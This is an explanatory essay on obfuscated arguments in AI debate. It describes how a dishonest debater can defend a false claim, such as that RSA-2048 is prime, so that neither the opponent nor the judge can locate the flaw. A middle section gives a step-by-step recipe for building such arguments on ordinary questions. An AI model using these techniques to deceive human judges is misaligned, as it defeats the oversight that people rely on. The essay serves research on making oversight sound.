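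Equal ability doesn't provide that guarantee. Suppose the dishonest debater picks two large primes, multiplies them and argues that the product is prime. It can tell in every round which part of the range contains a factor. An identical model that sees only the product would have to factor it to find out. As a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, a fresh copy of the same debater would notice that it didn't know the factors.

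In this case the dishonest debater benefits from knowing where the flaw is. If its opponent always disputes the part of the range more likely to contain the factor, the dishonest debater can cut the range so that the factor is in the slightly less likely part. One such cut leads the opponent into a branch with no flaw. The opponent can avoid this by choosing at random, but then it is again guessing where the flaw is.

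People normally set the question, so a debater would rarely get to choose the number it is about. But debaters do choose their own subclaims, and the logic example works with any uncertain statement. In a debate on any topic, a dishonest debater could multiply two secret primes and let A be a statement about a digit of the smaller one. It would know whether A was true, and its opponent would not.

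This trick requires a problem that a debater can make up together with its solution. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses which problems allow this, using the example of cryptographic hash functions, which are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. A debater can choose an input, compute the output and challenge its opponent to find an input that gives this output. The debater cannot do this when the output is fixed in advance, as in the proof-of-work puzzles that secure Bitcoin, because producing even one solved puzzle is hard. The post suggests that the difference is whether the debater is free to choose the output.

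### What inspecting the model could reveal

Letting the honest debater see its opponent's activations solves the problem of an opponent who keeps the primes secret, but it doesn't help when neither debater can locate the flaw. The same limit should apply to researchers who examine a model's activations for signs of lying. This is an inference from the definition of an obfuscated argument, not an experimental result.

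Suppose researchers could read everything the dishonest debater knows about 323. They would find the remainder of 157 from the primality test and the knowledge that 323 is composite, which would show that the model is defending a claim it disbelieves. But they would not find the factor 17, because the model never worked it out. If the model's activations contained some trace of the factor's position, an opponent that shared those activations could use it to pick the right subclaim.

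The result would also depend on which claim the researchers tested. They would find that the model considers "323 is prime" false but correctly considers "7 does not divide 323" very likely to be true. In an argument with a million leaves, the model could sincerely be 99.9999 per cent confident that each leaf is true, so even a perfect lie detector would flag none of them.

Inspection might still show whether a model could find a flaw if there were one. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes uses this ability to explain how the honest proof that a number is composite differs from the dishonest argument that it has no factors. In the honest proof, the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is correct, but they have no comparable way to tell whether an interval contains a factor. If researchers could detect this ability in a model's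 activations, they would know when its failure to find a flaw in a long argument was some reason to trust the argument and when it meant very little.

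## What the argument costs each side

A debater can defend the claim that RSA-2048 is prime with almost no computation, but finding the false step in its argument would take a single graphics processor about a trillion years.

### Making the argument

The dishonest debater cuts the range where the smaller prime *p* could lie in half, then does the same to whichever half its opponent disputes, until one number remains. Starting from all the numbers up to √*N*, this takes about 1,024 cuts, or three fewer if the debater starts from the narrower range that both sides can work out. For each cut, it adds the two ends of the range, halves the result, and names that number, which has at most 1,024 binary digits. The whole defence takes about a thousand easy sums and a million binary digits, or 130 kilobytes.

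The debater can write even less than that. If both sides agree always to cut in the middle, the opponent can work out every cut for itself, so one sentence is enough to describe a tree with nearly 2 × 10³⁰⁷ leaves.

The honest debater can also compute its own argument, but has difficulty answering its opponent's. Testing RSA-2048 for primality takes about 2,000 squarings and roughly 1,000 further multiplications to combine the results. Written out in full, the remainders come to about six million binary digits, which is longer than the dishonest debater's side but less than a megabyte.

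### Refuting it

In the debate about 323, the honest debater reached the flaw by choosing the upper half of the range four times. If 1 stands for an upper half and 0 for a lower half, its choices were 1111, which is binary for 15. The range began at 2, so these choices led to 2 + 15 = 17, a factor of 323. The choices 0110, or 6, would have led to 8 instead.

Each choice therefore gives one binary digit of a number, and if a debater always picked the false half, that number would be the factor. A debater with a reliable method for choosing could run this binary search alone, so refuting the argument reliably is as hard as factoring.

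With such a method, factoring RSA-2048 would take at most about 1,020 times as much computation as making one choice. Conversely, a debater that has factored the number can answer every round by comparing *p* with the cut. The thousandfold or so difference between the two tasks matters little when one of them is infeasible.

An imperfect method would be enough for factoring, because a division at the end can check the answer. A method that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would get all 1,020 choices right in about 36 per cent of attempts. One that is right 99 per cent of the time would succeed about once in 28,000 attempts, provided it does not repeat the same mistakes. That many attempts would still take little computation. So if factoring RSA-2048 is infeasible, no feasible method can pick the false half with even 99 per cent accuracy.

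An honest debater without such a method has to guess. After *d* rounds, it reaches the false leaf with probability 2^(−*d*), or about one in 10³⁰⁷ for 1,020 rounds. It can improve its odds by choosing a random prime in the range and always disputing the half that contains that prime. Since about one number in 710 is prime, this makes success 710 times as likely, or about one in 10³⁰⁴.

Guessing can sometimes find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a conjunctive argument if debaters picking subclaims at random would find a flaw, which may require arguments to be "small relative to the computation used during training". Suppose an argument has a depth of 20 and about a million leaves, one of them false. Over ten million training debates, an honest debater that guesses would reach the false leaf about ten times. But a dishonest debater that wins 999,999 debates in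 a million has little reason to change unless the penalty for a loss is about a million times the reward for a win, and with RSA-2048 no training run would ever produce the loss.

### Where factoring stands in late 2026

The largest RSA challenge number with published factors is RSA-896, which has 896 binary digits. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives both primes and reports having factored the number on 19 September with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anybody can multiply the primes to check. Sixteen days earlier Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, had posted a factor of the slightly smaller RSA-260. Before that, nobody had factored a new RSA challenge number since 2020, according to Hall (2026), in *What’s the tech behind the record-breaking RSA-260 crack?*

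Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, as Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) puts RSA-2048 at about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times the difficulty of RSA-896. That ratio follows from the usual estimate for the number field sieve, the best publicly known method for numbers of this size. Its cost grows roughly as

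exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

The exponent is about 56.7 for RSA-896 and 81.0 for RSA-2048, a difference of 24.3, and e^24.3 is about 35 billion. Multiplying the 30 GPU-years for RSA-896 by this factor gives about 10¹² GPU-years for RSA-2048, or a million years on a million GPUs. This extrapolation is rough because the formula leaves out memory and other practical requirements. If it is about right, picking the false half in all 1,020 rounds takes an average of a billion GPU-years per round.

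Attacks on smaller RSA keys are improving quickly. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys in November, while 2,048-bit keys remained secure. Rumours then spread that somebody had broken RSA-2048. Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing them at the end of the month, but Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence for them.

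In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the new US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They do not name an algorithm or mention RSA or factoring, and they are withholding their methods, so the announcement neither confirms nor rules out a faster way to factor. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times had reported two days earlier, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048.

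Whether the debaters can find the argument's flaw depends on what they can compute or look up. In August 2026 a dishonest debater could have argued that RSA-896 was prime, and its opponent would have had to guess which half to dispute in each round. Now the opponent can look up the number's smaller prime factor and dispute the right half every time. A fast factoring method would let the opponent do this for RSA-2048 and every number like it.

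### Other problems with hidden solutions

Even then, a dishonest debater could build its argument on another search problem. Both debaters must be able to prove that a solution exists, and the judge must be able to check a proposed solution, but finding one must take too much computation.

For example, when the powers of 2 from 2^0 to 2^9 are divided by 11, the remainders are 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6, so every number from 1 to 10 appears exactly once. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that no power of 2 leaves a remainder of 7, and splits the claim into "no power from 0 to 4" and "no power from 5 to 9". The honest debater can see from the list that the second half is false, because 2^7 leaves a remainder of 7. With a prime of several hundred digits in place of 11, and a suitable number in place of 2, each possible remainder except 0 still appears exactly once, but the list is too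 long for anyone to write out. Both debaters know that exactly one power in the range leaves the remainder in question, but neither knows which half contains it. If the debate reaches a single power, the judge can check it by repeated squaring.

The discrete logarithm problem doesn't fully protect the dishonest debater, because the best methods for solving it modulo large primes resemble those for factoring, and a breakthrough on one problem might carry over to the other.

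Wrong Proof, the problem of finding an incorrect line in a huge proof of a contradiction, covers a much wider range. Goldberg and Papadimitriou introduced it to help unify the study of TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions are quick to check. TFNP has several well-studied subclasses, each based on a theorem that guarantees a solution. One such theorem is that every finite network of one-way links without loops has a point with no link leading out, because anyone following the links must eventually stop. But the walk could take longer than the age of the universe in a network with 2¹⁰⁰ points.

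Goldberg and Papadimitriou show that Wrong Proof is at least as hard as every problem in five of these subclasses. A fast general method for finding wrong lines would therefore solve all of those problems, while a fast factoring method would solve only one of the problems that translate into Wrong Proof.

In debate, the rule "cut the range in the middle" works much like the small circuit in Wrong Proof, because each can produce any requested part of an enormous argument. Wrong Proof has no judge or opponent, so the difficulty of finding the error does not come from the rules of debate.

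An argument can be flawed even when its conclusion is true. Li, Li and Ren (2026) study the related problem of finding an invalid step in a supposed proof of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two pigeons. The principle is true, but any correct proof of it in a simple proof system called resolution has to be extremely long. Anyone who sees a much shorter proof therefore knows that some step is invalid, without knowing which one.

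### What limited computing power does to the theory

The 2018 guarantee for debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano use three classes of problems from complexity theory to describe what happens without that assumption. In all three, the judge is limited to computations whose number of steps is at most some fixed power of the question's length.

- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is working out who wins a board game that lasts a limited number of moves. Debate between unlimited debaters can settle all of these.
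- **NEXP** contains the problems where a correct "yes" has a proof that a computer can check, but the proof may be exponentially long. Its length can double each time the question gets one digit longer. Unlimited debaters can settle these too with cross-examination, which forces a debater's answers to fit together as if it were reading from one fixed text.
- **MA** contains the problems where a correct "yes" has a proof short enough to write out, and a quick check that uses random choices can tell good proofs from bad ones with high probability. The letters stand for Merlin, who supplies the proof, and Arthur, who checks it. If the debaters themselves can do only quick computations, people can trust only conclusions in this class.

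MA is contained in PSPACE, which is contained in NEXP. The class drops to MA when debaters are limited, because they can search only as much of an argument as they could write down. A longer argument may contain flaws that neither side can find.

Having enough computing power to check every step removes most of the reason for a recursive debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that both debaters can then write out their full proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human can look for errors. A commenter on their post suggested a similar method, in which the debaters quote unsupported passages from each other's written arguments. According to a reply, this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but it cannot go beyond the complexity class MA.

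The correct answer about RSA-2048 has a proof that short. The honest debater could write out its six million digits, and a computer could check them all. This may be why Barnes and Christiano do not expect the factoring example to cause trouble. They are more concerned about cases where an expert has good grounds for being 90 per cent confident in an answer but cannot write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

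### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras showed in 2023 how much debate can achieve when the argument is short enough to write out. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. The task is a computation of *T* steps, some of which query the oracle. For instance, reviewing the research on caffeine and learning might involve asking the oracle whether each study's methods have clear flaws.

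One debater writes out all *T* steps, predicting the oracle's answer wherever the computation needs one. The opponent goes through them and points to a step it considers wrong. The judge checks that step and declares a winner. The number of questions to real people does not grow with *T*, and the honest debater needs at most on the order of *T* log *T* steps, even if its opponent computes for far longer. If *T* is a million, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20, so that limit is a constant multiple of 20 million steps. The method is called "doubly-efficient" because it requires little work from both the judge and the honest debater.

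The method can also handle questions on which people disagree. The debater predicts a probability, say 70 per cent for "yes", and the two sides together produce a random answer with that probability. If the opponent disputes the 70 per cent, the judge asks the oracle the question several times and compares the results.

This rule defeats the argument about RSA-2048, because a dishonest debater that has to write out its whole case would need a separate line for each number in the range, or nearly 2 × 10³⁰⁷ lines. The honest debater would need to write out only about 3,000 multiplications. Splitting the range takes little work only because recursive debate lets a debater leave almost all of its argument unwritten.

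The same requirement limits the honest side when an argument has to be much longer for people to follow it than for the system to use it. If an argument takes the system *t* steps but takes *t*¹⁰⁰ steps in a form people can follow, an answer that takes the system ten steps would need a written argument of 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

### When the debaters' own answer is "unknown"

A 2024 extension of the model adds a second oracle to try to recover the efficiency of recursion. This oracle represents what the AI debaters can work out with their own skills, and it can answer every question the human oracle can, and more. Either oracle can also return "unknown".

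Suppose a computation asks the debaters' oracle *t* questions, and each answer expands into *t* steps that people can judge. Writing out everything takes *t*² steps. In a recursive debate, one debater writes the *t* questions and answers, the opponent disputes one answer, and the first debater expands only that one, for a total of 2*t* steps. With *t* = 1,000, that is 2,000 steps instead of a million. With *k* levels of expansion, the number of steps falls from about *t*^*k* to about *k* × *t*, which for *t* = 1,000 and *k* = 5 means 5,000 steps instead of 10¹⁵.

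The saving depends on the opponent knowing which answer to dispute. A dishonest debater can choose only questions to which the debaters' oracle returns "unknown", and give each a definite answer. For example, when it divides the range for RSA-2048 into *t* intervals, the truthful reply about each interval is "unknown". The dishonest debater answers "no" for every interval, and all but one of those answers are correct.

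The honest debater consults the same oracle and also gets "unknown" every time. It can see that the dishonest debater has claimed knowledge it doesn't have, but these rules only let it dispute an answer, not the claim to know it. Prover-estimator debate, a later proposal, is meant to close this gap. Unless the gap is closed, the honest debater has to expand all *t* answers to be sure of finding the wrong one. That brings its work back to *t*² steps, while the dishonest debater still needs only 2*t*.

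## Building such arguments about ordinary questions

A dishonest debater can also defend a false answer this way on questions outside number theory. Barnes and Christiano give a method for building obfuscated arguments that works on any topic where the debater can think of relevant claims that nobody can easily settle.

### The recipe

The debater starts with an answer it has to defend, which may or may not be true. It then follows these steps:

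1. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Check that the subclaim has enough substance to support the answer if people accept it, even if it is actually false.
3. Check that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Treat whichever of these two the opponent disputes as the new answer to defend, and go back to step 1.

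As in the logic example, step 1 leaves the opponent unsure whether the flaw is in the subclaim or in the inference from it, and adds no flaws to sound branches. Step 2 makes the inference easy to defend, which matters when the subclaim is false.

### The recipe applied to melting ice

One question Barnes and colleagues used was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when an ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts while floating in water. The level stays the same. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same weight, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface.

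Suppose a dishonest debater has to argue that the level goes down. (The argument below is much smaller than the ones the team built.) Both debaters can see the ice, but nobody has weighed it. Their best guess is 310 grams, which would melt into 310 millilitres of water, and they think the true figure is as likely to be higher as lower. The dishonest debater offers two subclaims:

- The ice takes up more than 310 millilitres below the surface.
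- The ice melts into no more than 310 millilitres of water.

If both subclaims were true, the level would have to fall. But the two volumes are equal, so exactly one subclaim is false. The second is false if the volume is 320 millilitres, and the first is false if it is 295. The honest debater knows all this but can't tell which subclaim to dispute.

The dishonest debater has an even chance of defending the truth whichever subclaim the honest debater disputes. Suppose the honest debater disputes the second, and the ice really weighs 320 grams, so that subclaim is false. The dishonest debater now needs a reason to think that the ice weighs no more than 310 grams. It claims that the bubble holds more than 40 millilitres of air, a figure it chose so that the honest debater cannot tell whether the claim is true.

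Suppose the bubble really holds 25 millilitres. If the honest debater disputes the bubble's size, it has found a false claim. If it disputes the inference from the bubble to the weight, the dishonest debater can assume a bubble of at least 40 millilitres. It can then leave out 15 millilitres of ice, or about 14 grams, and calculate a weight of 306 grams instead of 320. The calculation is correct given the assumption, so the dishonest debater wins.

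Barnes and Christiano conclude that after many repetitions, the debater either is defending a true claim or has many false but relevant assumptions that make a false claim easy to defend. For example, if the honest debater always disputes the inference, its opponent collects one assumption per round. After ten rounds, the chance that all ten assumptions are true is one in 1,024, if each independently has an even chance of being true.

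The honest debater could settle the first round by weighing the ice, so in practice a dishonest debater needs subclaims that are harder to settle than these.

### Spreading out a false total

Barnes and colleagues describe another method, which works for questions about quantities when debaters can count small groups exactly but can only estimate large ones. Suppose both debaters know from the ticket scanners that 40,960 people are in a stadium, and the dishonest debater claims there are 40,968. The dishonest debater estimates the number in each half, adjusts both estimates by the same amount so that they add up to 40,968, and presents them as exact counts.

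The honest debater has only the same estimates as the dishonest one, so it has to guess which half to dispute. The figure for each half is on average four too high. In the next round the average excess is two, then one. After 12 rounds, the dishonest debater has spread the eight extra people over 4,096 groups of about ten, and the average excess is 1/512 of a person per group. If the estimates are good, the figure for most of these groups is exactly right, so a judge who counts one will usually find no error.

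### The physics debates

In 2019 Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther, and ran into a flaw she couldn't locate. She was confident that without friction they must squirt equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that a fluid's pressure is lower where the fluid flows faster, to suggest that one pipe had a higher pressure and would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't point to the mistake. Because she played both sides, neither side knew anything the other didn't.

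The team wanted judges to decide debates on one very small claim, even though a judge might have found the perpetual motion argument simpler and more convincing. Weighing two large arguments seemed less likely to work on subjects the judge doesn't understand.

Most of the team's questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding but little mathematics. The debaters knew the physics well, and the team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes. Its early free-text debates had not worked reliably, even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team also avoided questions whose answers the debaters couldn't explain. It had trouble with a puzzle about slinkies because videos show what happens, but nobody on the team could convincingly explain why.

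For the later debates, Barnes and Christiano recruited judges online and found that many were inattentive or reasoned poorly. They added a screening test and accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to know the answer already. Someone else, who did not see the debate, answered the debaters' questions about what a puzzle meant.

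Barnes and Christiano published obfuscated arguments about three of the puzzles, drawn as trees of questions:

- **Icebergs.** Three baths are full to the brim, each with an iceberg floating in it. One iceberg contains an air bubble, one contains unfrozen water and one contains a railway spike. According to the book's answer, as neorich reports it in *Icebergs in baths what happens to water level*, the first two baths stay full when the ice melts and the level in the third goes down.
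- **A circular track.** A streetcar coasts without friction around a large circle and then switches to a smaller one. Does its speed increase, decrease or stay the same? A physics handout from UCSB, the University of California, Santa Barbara, gives the answer as unchanged. The rails push the car only sideways, at right angles to its motion, which changes its direction but not its speed.
- **A ball on a string.**

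The track puzzle shows how easily a false subclaim can pass for expert reasoning. A student who posted it to a physics forum (15ongm, in *Conservation of angular momentum energy question*) recalled a teacher saying that the rails do work on the car as it changes tracks. The claim is false, but anyone who accepted it could argue that the car speeds up.

In Barnes and Christiano's tree for the track, the dishonest answer is "It speeds up". The dishonest debater supports it by answering yes to two further questions, and supports those answers with others. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of the three trees except by checking every node, and at the early branch points it was unclear which half contained the flaw. As far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

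### Why honest arguments also grew large

For comparison, Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of the honest arguments about the track and the icebergs. With less than half of the argument expanded, the trees already had around 30 nodes. At the leaf where the debaters disagreed most, the honest debater gave about 100 per cent and the dishonest debater about 96 per cent.

Small disagreements like this can add up to opposite conclusions. If an argument needs 30 independent claims and each is 96 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all 30 are true is 29 per cent. A dishonest debater can therefore reject the conclusion while accepting that each step is very probably right.

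The judge must decide the debate at one leaf. The team scores the debaters by how much evidence there is for one debater's probabilities over the other's. Under a simple win-or-lose rule, a debater who said 99.99 per cent when the honest figure was 98 would win 98 per cent of the time, so debaters would have a reason to exaggerate. The team's scoring rule prevents this by heavily penalising a debater who is almost certain of something false.

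It also makes the honest debater's near-certainty hard to reward. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9 per cent and its opponent says 96. With logarithmic scoring, a judge should expect the honest figure to score better only if the judge is more than about 98.9 per cent sure that the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano similarly observed that judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side, and they thought this was probably unreasonable. People who had just failed an easy physics problem would rarely have grounds for such confidence.

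The honest argument about the icebergs had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached a leaf. At one node, the honest debater would probably have lost because the argument's author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support the claim. Fixing this would have required reorganising that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and buoyancy from both water and air.

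### Whether other experts could find the flaws

Barnes and Christiano, who proposed the problem, wrote these trees as worked examples. They give no figures for how often such arguments won debates. A commenter on their post noticed that the honest debater in the ball puzzle had doubted every part of the argument equally, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. The commenter asked whether other experts had seen the transcripts and could do better. Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically and would welcome such experiments. She added that people may not be naturally good at building these arguments, even if AI models could be.

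In her interview with Filan, Barnes said that the team had come up with a number of the arguments, "eyeballed them" and judged that a practised debater could produce more. She also said that some arguments about mechanics look suspicious to her, because using energy is usually simpler than using forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which arguments were reasonable. An expert might recognise a strange approach without finding the false step, but whether experts can do this reliably is also untested.

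The pipe debate shows that a debater can fail to find a flaw, but it is only one case. There is weaker evidence that an equally skilled opponent will usually fail too. Testing that would require giving fresh experts a time limit and counting how many found the false node.

### Experiments with language models

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had language models produce arguments whose flaws they then failed to locate. The closest is *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), which trained small Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, in prover-estimator debate on questions about long reading passages. In this kind of debate, one model (the prover) divides a claim into subclaims, and the other (the estimator) gives each subclaim a probability.

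The models learned very little. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover hardly changed from its starting model, which is unsurprising given that training lasted at most 100 rounds and updated the prover only every fifth round. Results for the two larger models were similar, although training the largest took four days.

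Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training. But in their sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50 per cent. Models that cannot yet break a claim into sensible subclaims are a poor test of whether a capable debater can obfuscate. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they built no test with hidden flaws and kept the debates shallow, which excluded many of the cases where obfuscation should arise.

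Other experiments measure how well debate works when the honest side has the relevant facts. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated each of 106 questions about three invented worlds three times. Both debaters had the full description of the relevant world, about a page long, so the honest one could check its opponent's factual claims against it. The dishonest side won 1.9 per cent of debates when the judge was the same size as the debaters, and 18.6 per cent when the judge had 8 billion parameters. Letting the judges check one to five facts raised these rates to as much as 9.4 and 26.1 per cent, partly because judges gave too much weight to true but irrelevant statements.

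The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes debates between people about long stories. Both debaters had the whole story, and judges who saw only excerpts reached about 84 per cent accuracy. The speaker set aside questions where even the simplest correct argument is too complex for any human judge, such as those that require going through an exponential number of cases.

An experiment on obfuscation would need debaters that know an answer is wrong but cannot check every step of the argument for it. Guan and Hou propose testing deep arguments with hidden flaws, where some branches take much more work to check than others, but only once models can learn the basic game.

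## Why the judge cannot tell the two sides apart

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a bridge design is safe. One debater, the author, argues that it is and supports this with 1,000 calculations, all of which have to be right. The other, the critic, says that one of the calculations is wrong but that it doesn't know which. The judge can check any single calculation but knows nothing about engineering.

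This debate can come about in two ways:

- **The unsafe bridge.** The bridge would collapse, and one of the 1,000 calculations is wrong. The critic is honest. It has studied thousands of designs and recognises that this one will fail, but it can't find the mistake.
- **The sound bridge.** The bridge would stand, and all 1,000 calculations are right. The critic is dishonest. It knows that the design is safe, but it wants to win the debate, so it repeats what an honest critic would say about the unsafe bridge.

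Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem of obfuscated arguments with a pair of cases like these, which they saw no way to tell apart. In both debates the judge sees a long argument, an author who says it is very probably free of flaws, and a critic who says it probably has one. If the judge checks a single calculation, it will always be correct for the sound bridge, and it will be correct 999 times out of 1,000 for the unsafe one.

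The two sides still look the same to the judge when both have to give an argument. In the debate about RSA-2048, the honest debater can say only that its opponent's argument has a flaw somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof of the primality test, because its own argument implies that the number has no factors on either side of *X*.

### Who has to prove what

The judge needs a rule for critics who claim there is a flaw without locating it. Each of the two obvious rules would lead the judge to misjudge one bridge.

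| Rule | Unsafe bridge | Sound bridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The critic must locate the flaw | approved, wrongly | approved, rightly |
| Asserting a flaw is enough | rejected, rightly | rejected, wrongly |

Recursive debate requires the critic to locate the flaw. The critic of the unsafe bridge can only guess where it is, so the author wins 999 debates out of 1,000.

If a debater can defeat an argument just by asserting that it has a flaw, no long argument can win. The critic of the sound bridge doesn't have to read the calculations. When both answers to a question need long arguments, each debater can defeat the other's argument, and the debate ends in a draw.

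The judge could discourage false alarms by taking points from a critic who asserts a flaw that isn't there, but only in test debates, where somebody already knows the answer. In any other debate, the judge can't tell that an alarm is false without first knowing whether the argument has a flaw, which is the question it is trying to settle.

A dishonest critic is easier to deal with when it names a specific error. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an experiment with debates between language models, includes a prompt for such a critic. If the other model's solution is correct, the critic has to persuade the judge that it contains a fatal flaw, for instance by inventing a plausible error or misrepresenting a valid step. It may lie freely, but it has to give its single most convincing argument, so the judge has a particular claim to examine. If a critic says only that there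 is a mistake somewhere in 1,000 calculations, the judge can only examine the calculations themselves.

The designers of a debate can choose whether it errs by accepting false arguments or by rejecting true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol, prover-estimator debate, cannot distinguish true from false arguments when small doubts about the subclaims could overturn the conclusion. It rejects both, which protects people from an unsafe bridge but also denies them a sound one.

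### Why spot checks fail

The judge could check some of the calculations itself. Neither debater can tell it where to look, so it might as well choose at random. If one of 1,000 calculations is wrong, checking 100 of them finds the mistake 10 per cent of the time.

The other 90 per cent of the time, all 100 checks come out clean, as they always do for the sound bridge. The table shows how little a judge learns from clean checks if it starts out thinking the two bridges are equally likely.

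| Calculations checked | Chance of finding the mistake, if there is one | Chance that there is a mistake, if all checks are clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 47% |
| 500 | 50% | 33% |
| 900 | 90% | 9% |
| 990 | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% |

After checking 100 calculations and finding no error, the judge still sees a 47 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, down from 50 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure that the argument is sound, it has to check 990 of the 1,000 calculations. If the argument had a million calculations, the judge would have to check 990,000, which would take more than eight years of full-time work at one a minute.

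As long as the dishonest critic behaves exactly as the honest one would, the two debates differ only when a check hits the mistake, so weighing the debaters' words more cleverly can't help the judge tell them apart. With 100 checks, a judge that approves the sound bridge 95 per cent of the time must approve the unsafe one at least 85 per cent of the time. The judge can lower both figures by being stricter but can't move them more than ten percentage points apart.

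Li and colleagues prove a more general limit. They assume that a debate treats human judgement as a black box, so the debaters and the judge can learn how people judge only by asking them questions. The number of questions they need then depends on how easily errors in the subclaims can overturn the conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, a debater claims that 50 of 99 published studies support a conclusion, and the majority decides. If even one of the 50 is unsound, the majority goes the other way, so the opponent has to check all 50.

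A single false subclaim is enough to break a conjunctive argument. If no better kind of argument supports the claim, the limit that Li and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the number of leaves. New debate rules alone therefore can't make spot checks work on such arguments. The designers would have to require a different kind of argument or use some further structure in human judgements.

The problem also arises without an opponent. In iterated amplification, a related proposal, a model answers a hard question by dividing it into easier ones and combining the answers. According to a reply under Barnes and Christiano's post, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a division that includes questions the model can't answer. The resulting tree of questions leads to a wrong answer, but people can't always tell it from a good tree unless they unpack the whole tree.

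Checking every step does separate the two bridges, but it also removes most of the reason for holding a debate.

### Cross-examination and scored probabilities

Cross-examination, a rule the OpenAI team had already adopted, doesn't always help the judge. It lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent to expose inconsistent answers. But an opponent that doesn't know where the flaw in its argument is can commit to every detail and stay consistent, as in the debate about 323.

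The designer of the unsafe bridge commits to all 1,000 calculations at the start, and the critic still doesn't know which one is wrong. The designer of the sound bridge is just as consistent, so the judge can't use consistency to tell them apart.

The team's experiments with people illustrate how little trouble this gives a dishonest debater. A person can't be saved and copied, so one substitute was a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement and had to answer questions about it. This rewarded debaters for leaving their teammates clear notes. For the argument that RSA-2048 is prime, one line would be enough, telling the teammate to cut the range in the middle and say that neither half contains a factor. A teammate who followed it would never contradict anything the debater had said.

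The team also scored debaters on the probabilities they stated. Suppose the author says each calculation is 99.999 per cent likely to be right, and the critic says 99.9 per cent, which is the correct figure if one of the 1,000 is wrong and nobody knows which. The judge checks one calculation at random, and each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the judge finds. The author scores about 0.001 more than the critic if the calculation is right, and about 4.6 less if it is wrong.

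On average, this favours the honest side in both debates. The critic of the unsafe bridge gains about 0.0036 per debate (4.6 × 0.001, minus roughly 0.001 for the debates where the calculation is right), while the critic of the sound bridge loses about 0.001. But the honest critic's gain comes entirely from the one debate in 1,000 that lands on the wrong calculation. In the other 999 it loses by the same margin as the dishonest critic, so a judge who sees only one debate can seldom tell from the scores which critic is honest.

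The debater defending the unsafe bridge can avoid even this small average loss, without giving up its conclusion, by also saying 99.9 per cent. It can say that all its doubts concern one figure, such as the strength of the steel, and that if this figure is right, so is every calculation. The chance that all 1,000 are right is then 99.9 per cent. The critic believes that exactly one is wrong, so it puts that chance at zero. The two debaters therefore disagree completely about the bridge while giving the same probability for every calculation.

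Barnes and Christiano's rule on conditioning reveals the disagreement by making the critic state how likely each calculation is to be right if all the earlier ones are. The critic's figures start at 99.9 per cent and fall slowly to 99.8 for the 501st calculation, then faster, to 50 for the 999th and zero for the last. The author still gives the last calculation a high probability, so the judge now has a clear reason to examine that one.

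When the judge checks the last calculation, however, it is nearly always right, even for the unsafe bridge, because the mistake is nearly always among the other 999. The critic's figure of zero was correct, since it applied only if the first 999 were all right, but the judge doesn't know that one of them is wrong. The dishonest critic of the sound bridge can give the same figures, and the judge will see the same result.

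### Whether a dishonest argument looks suspicious

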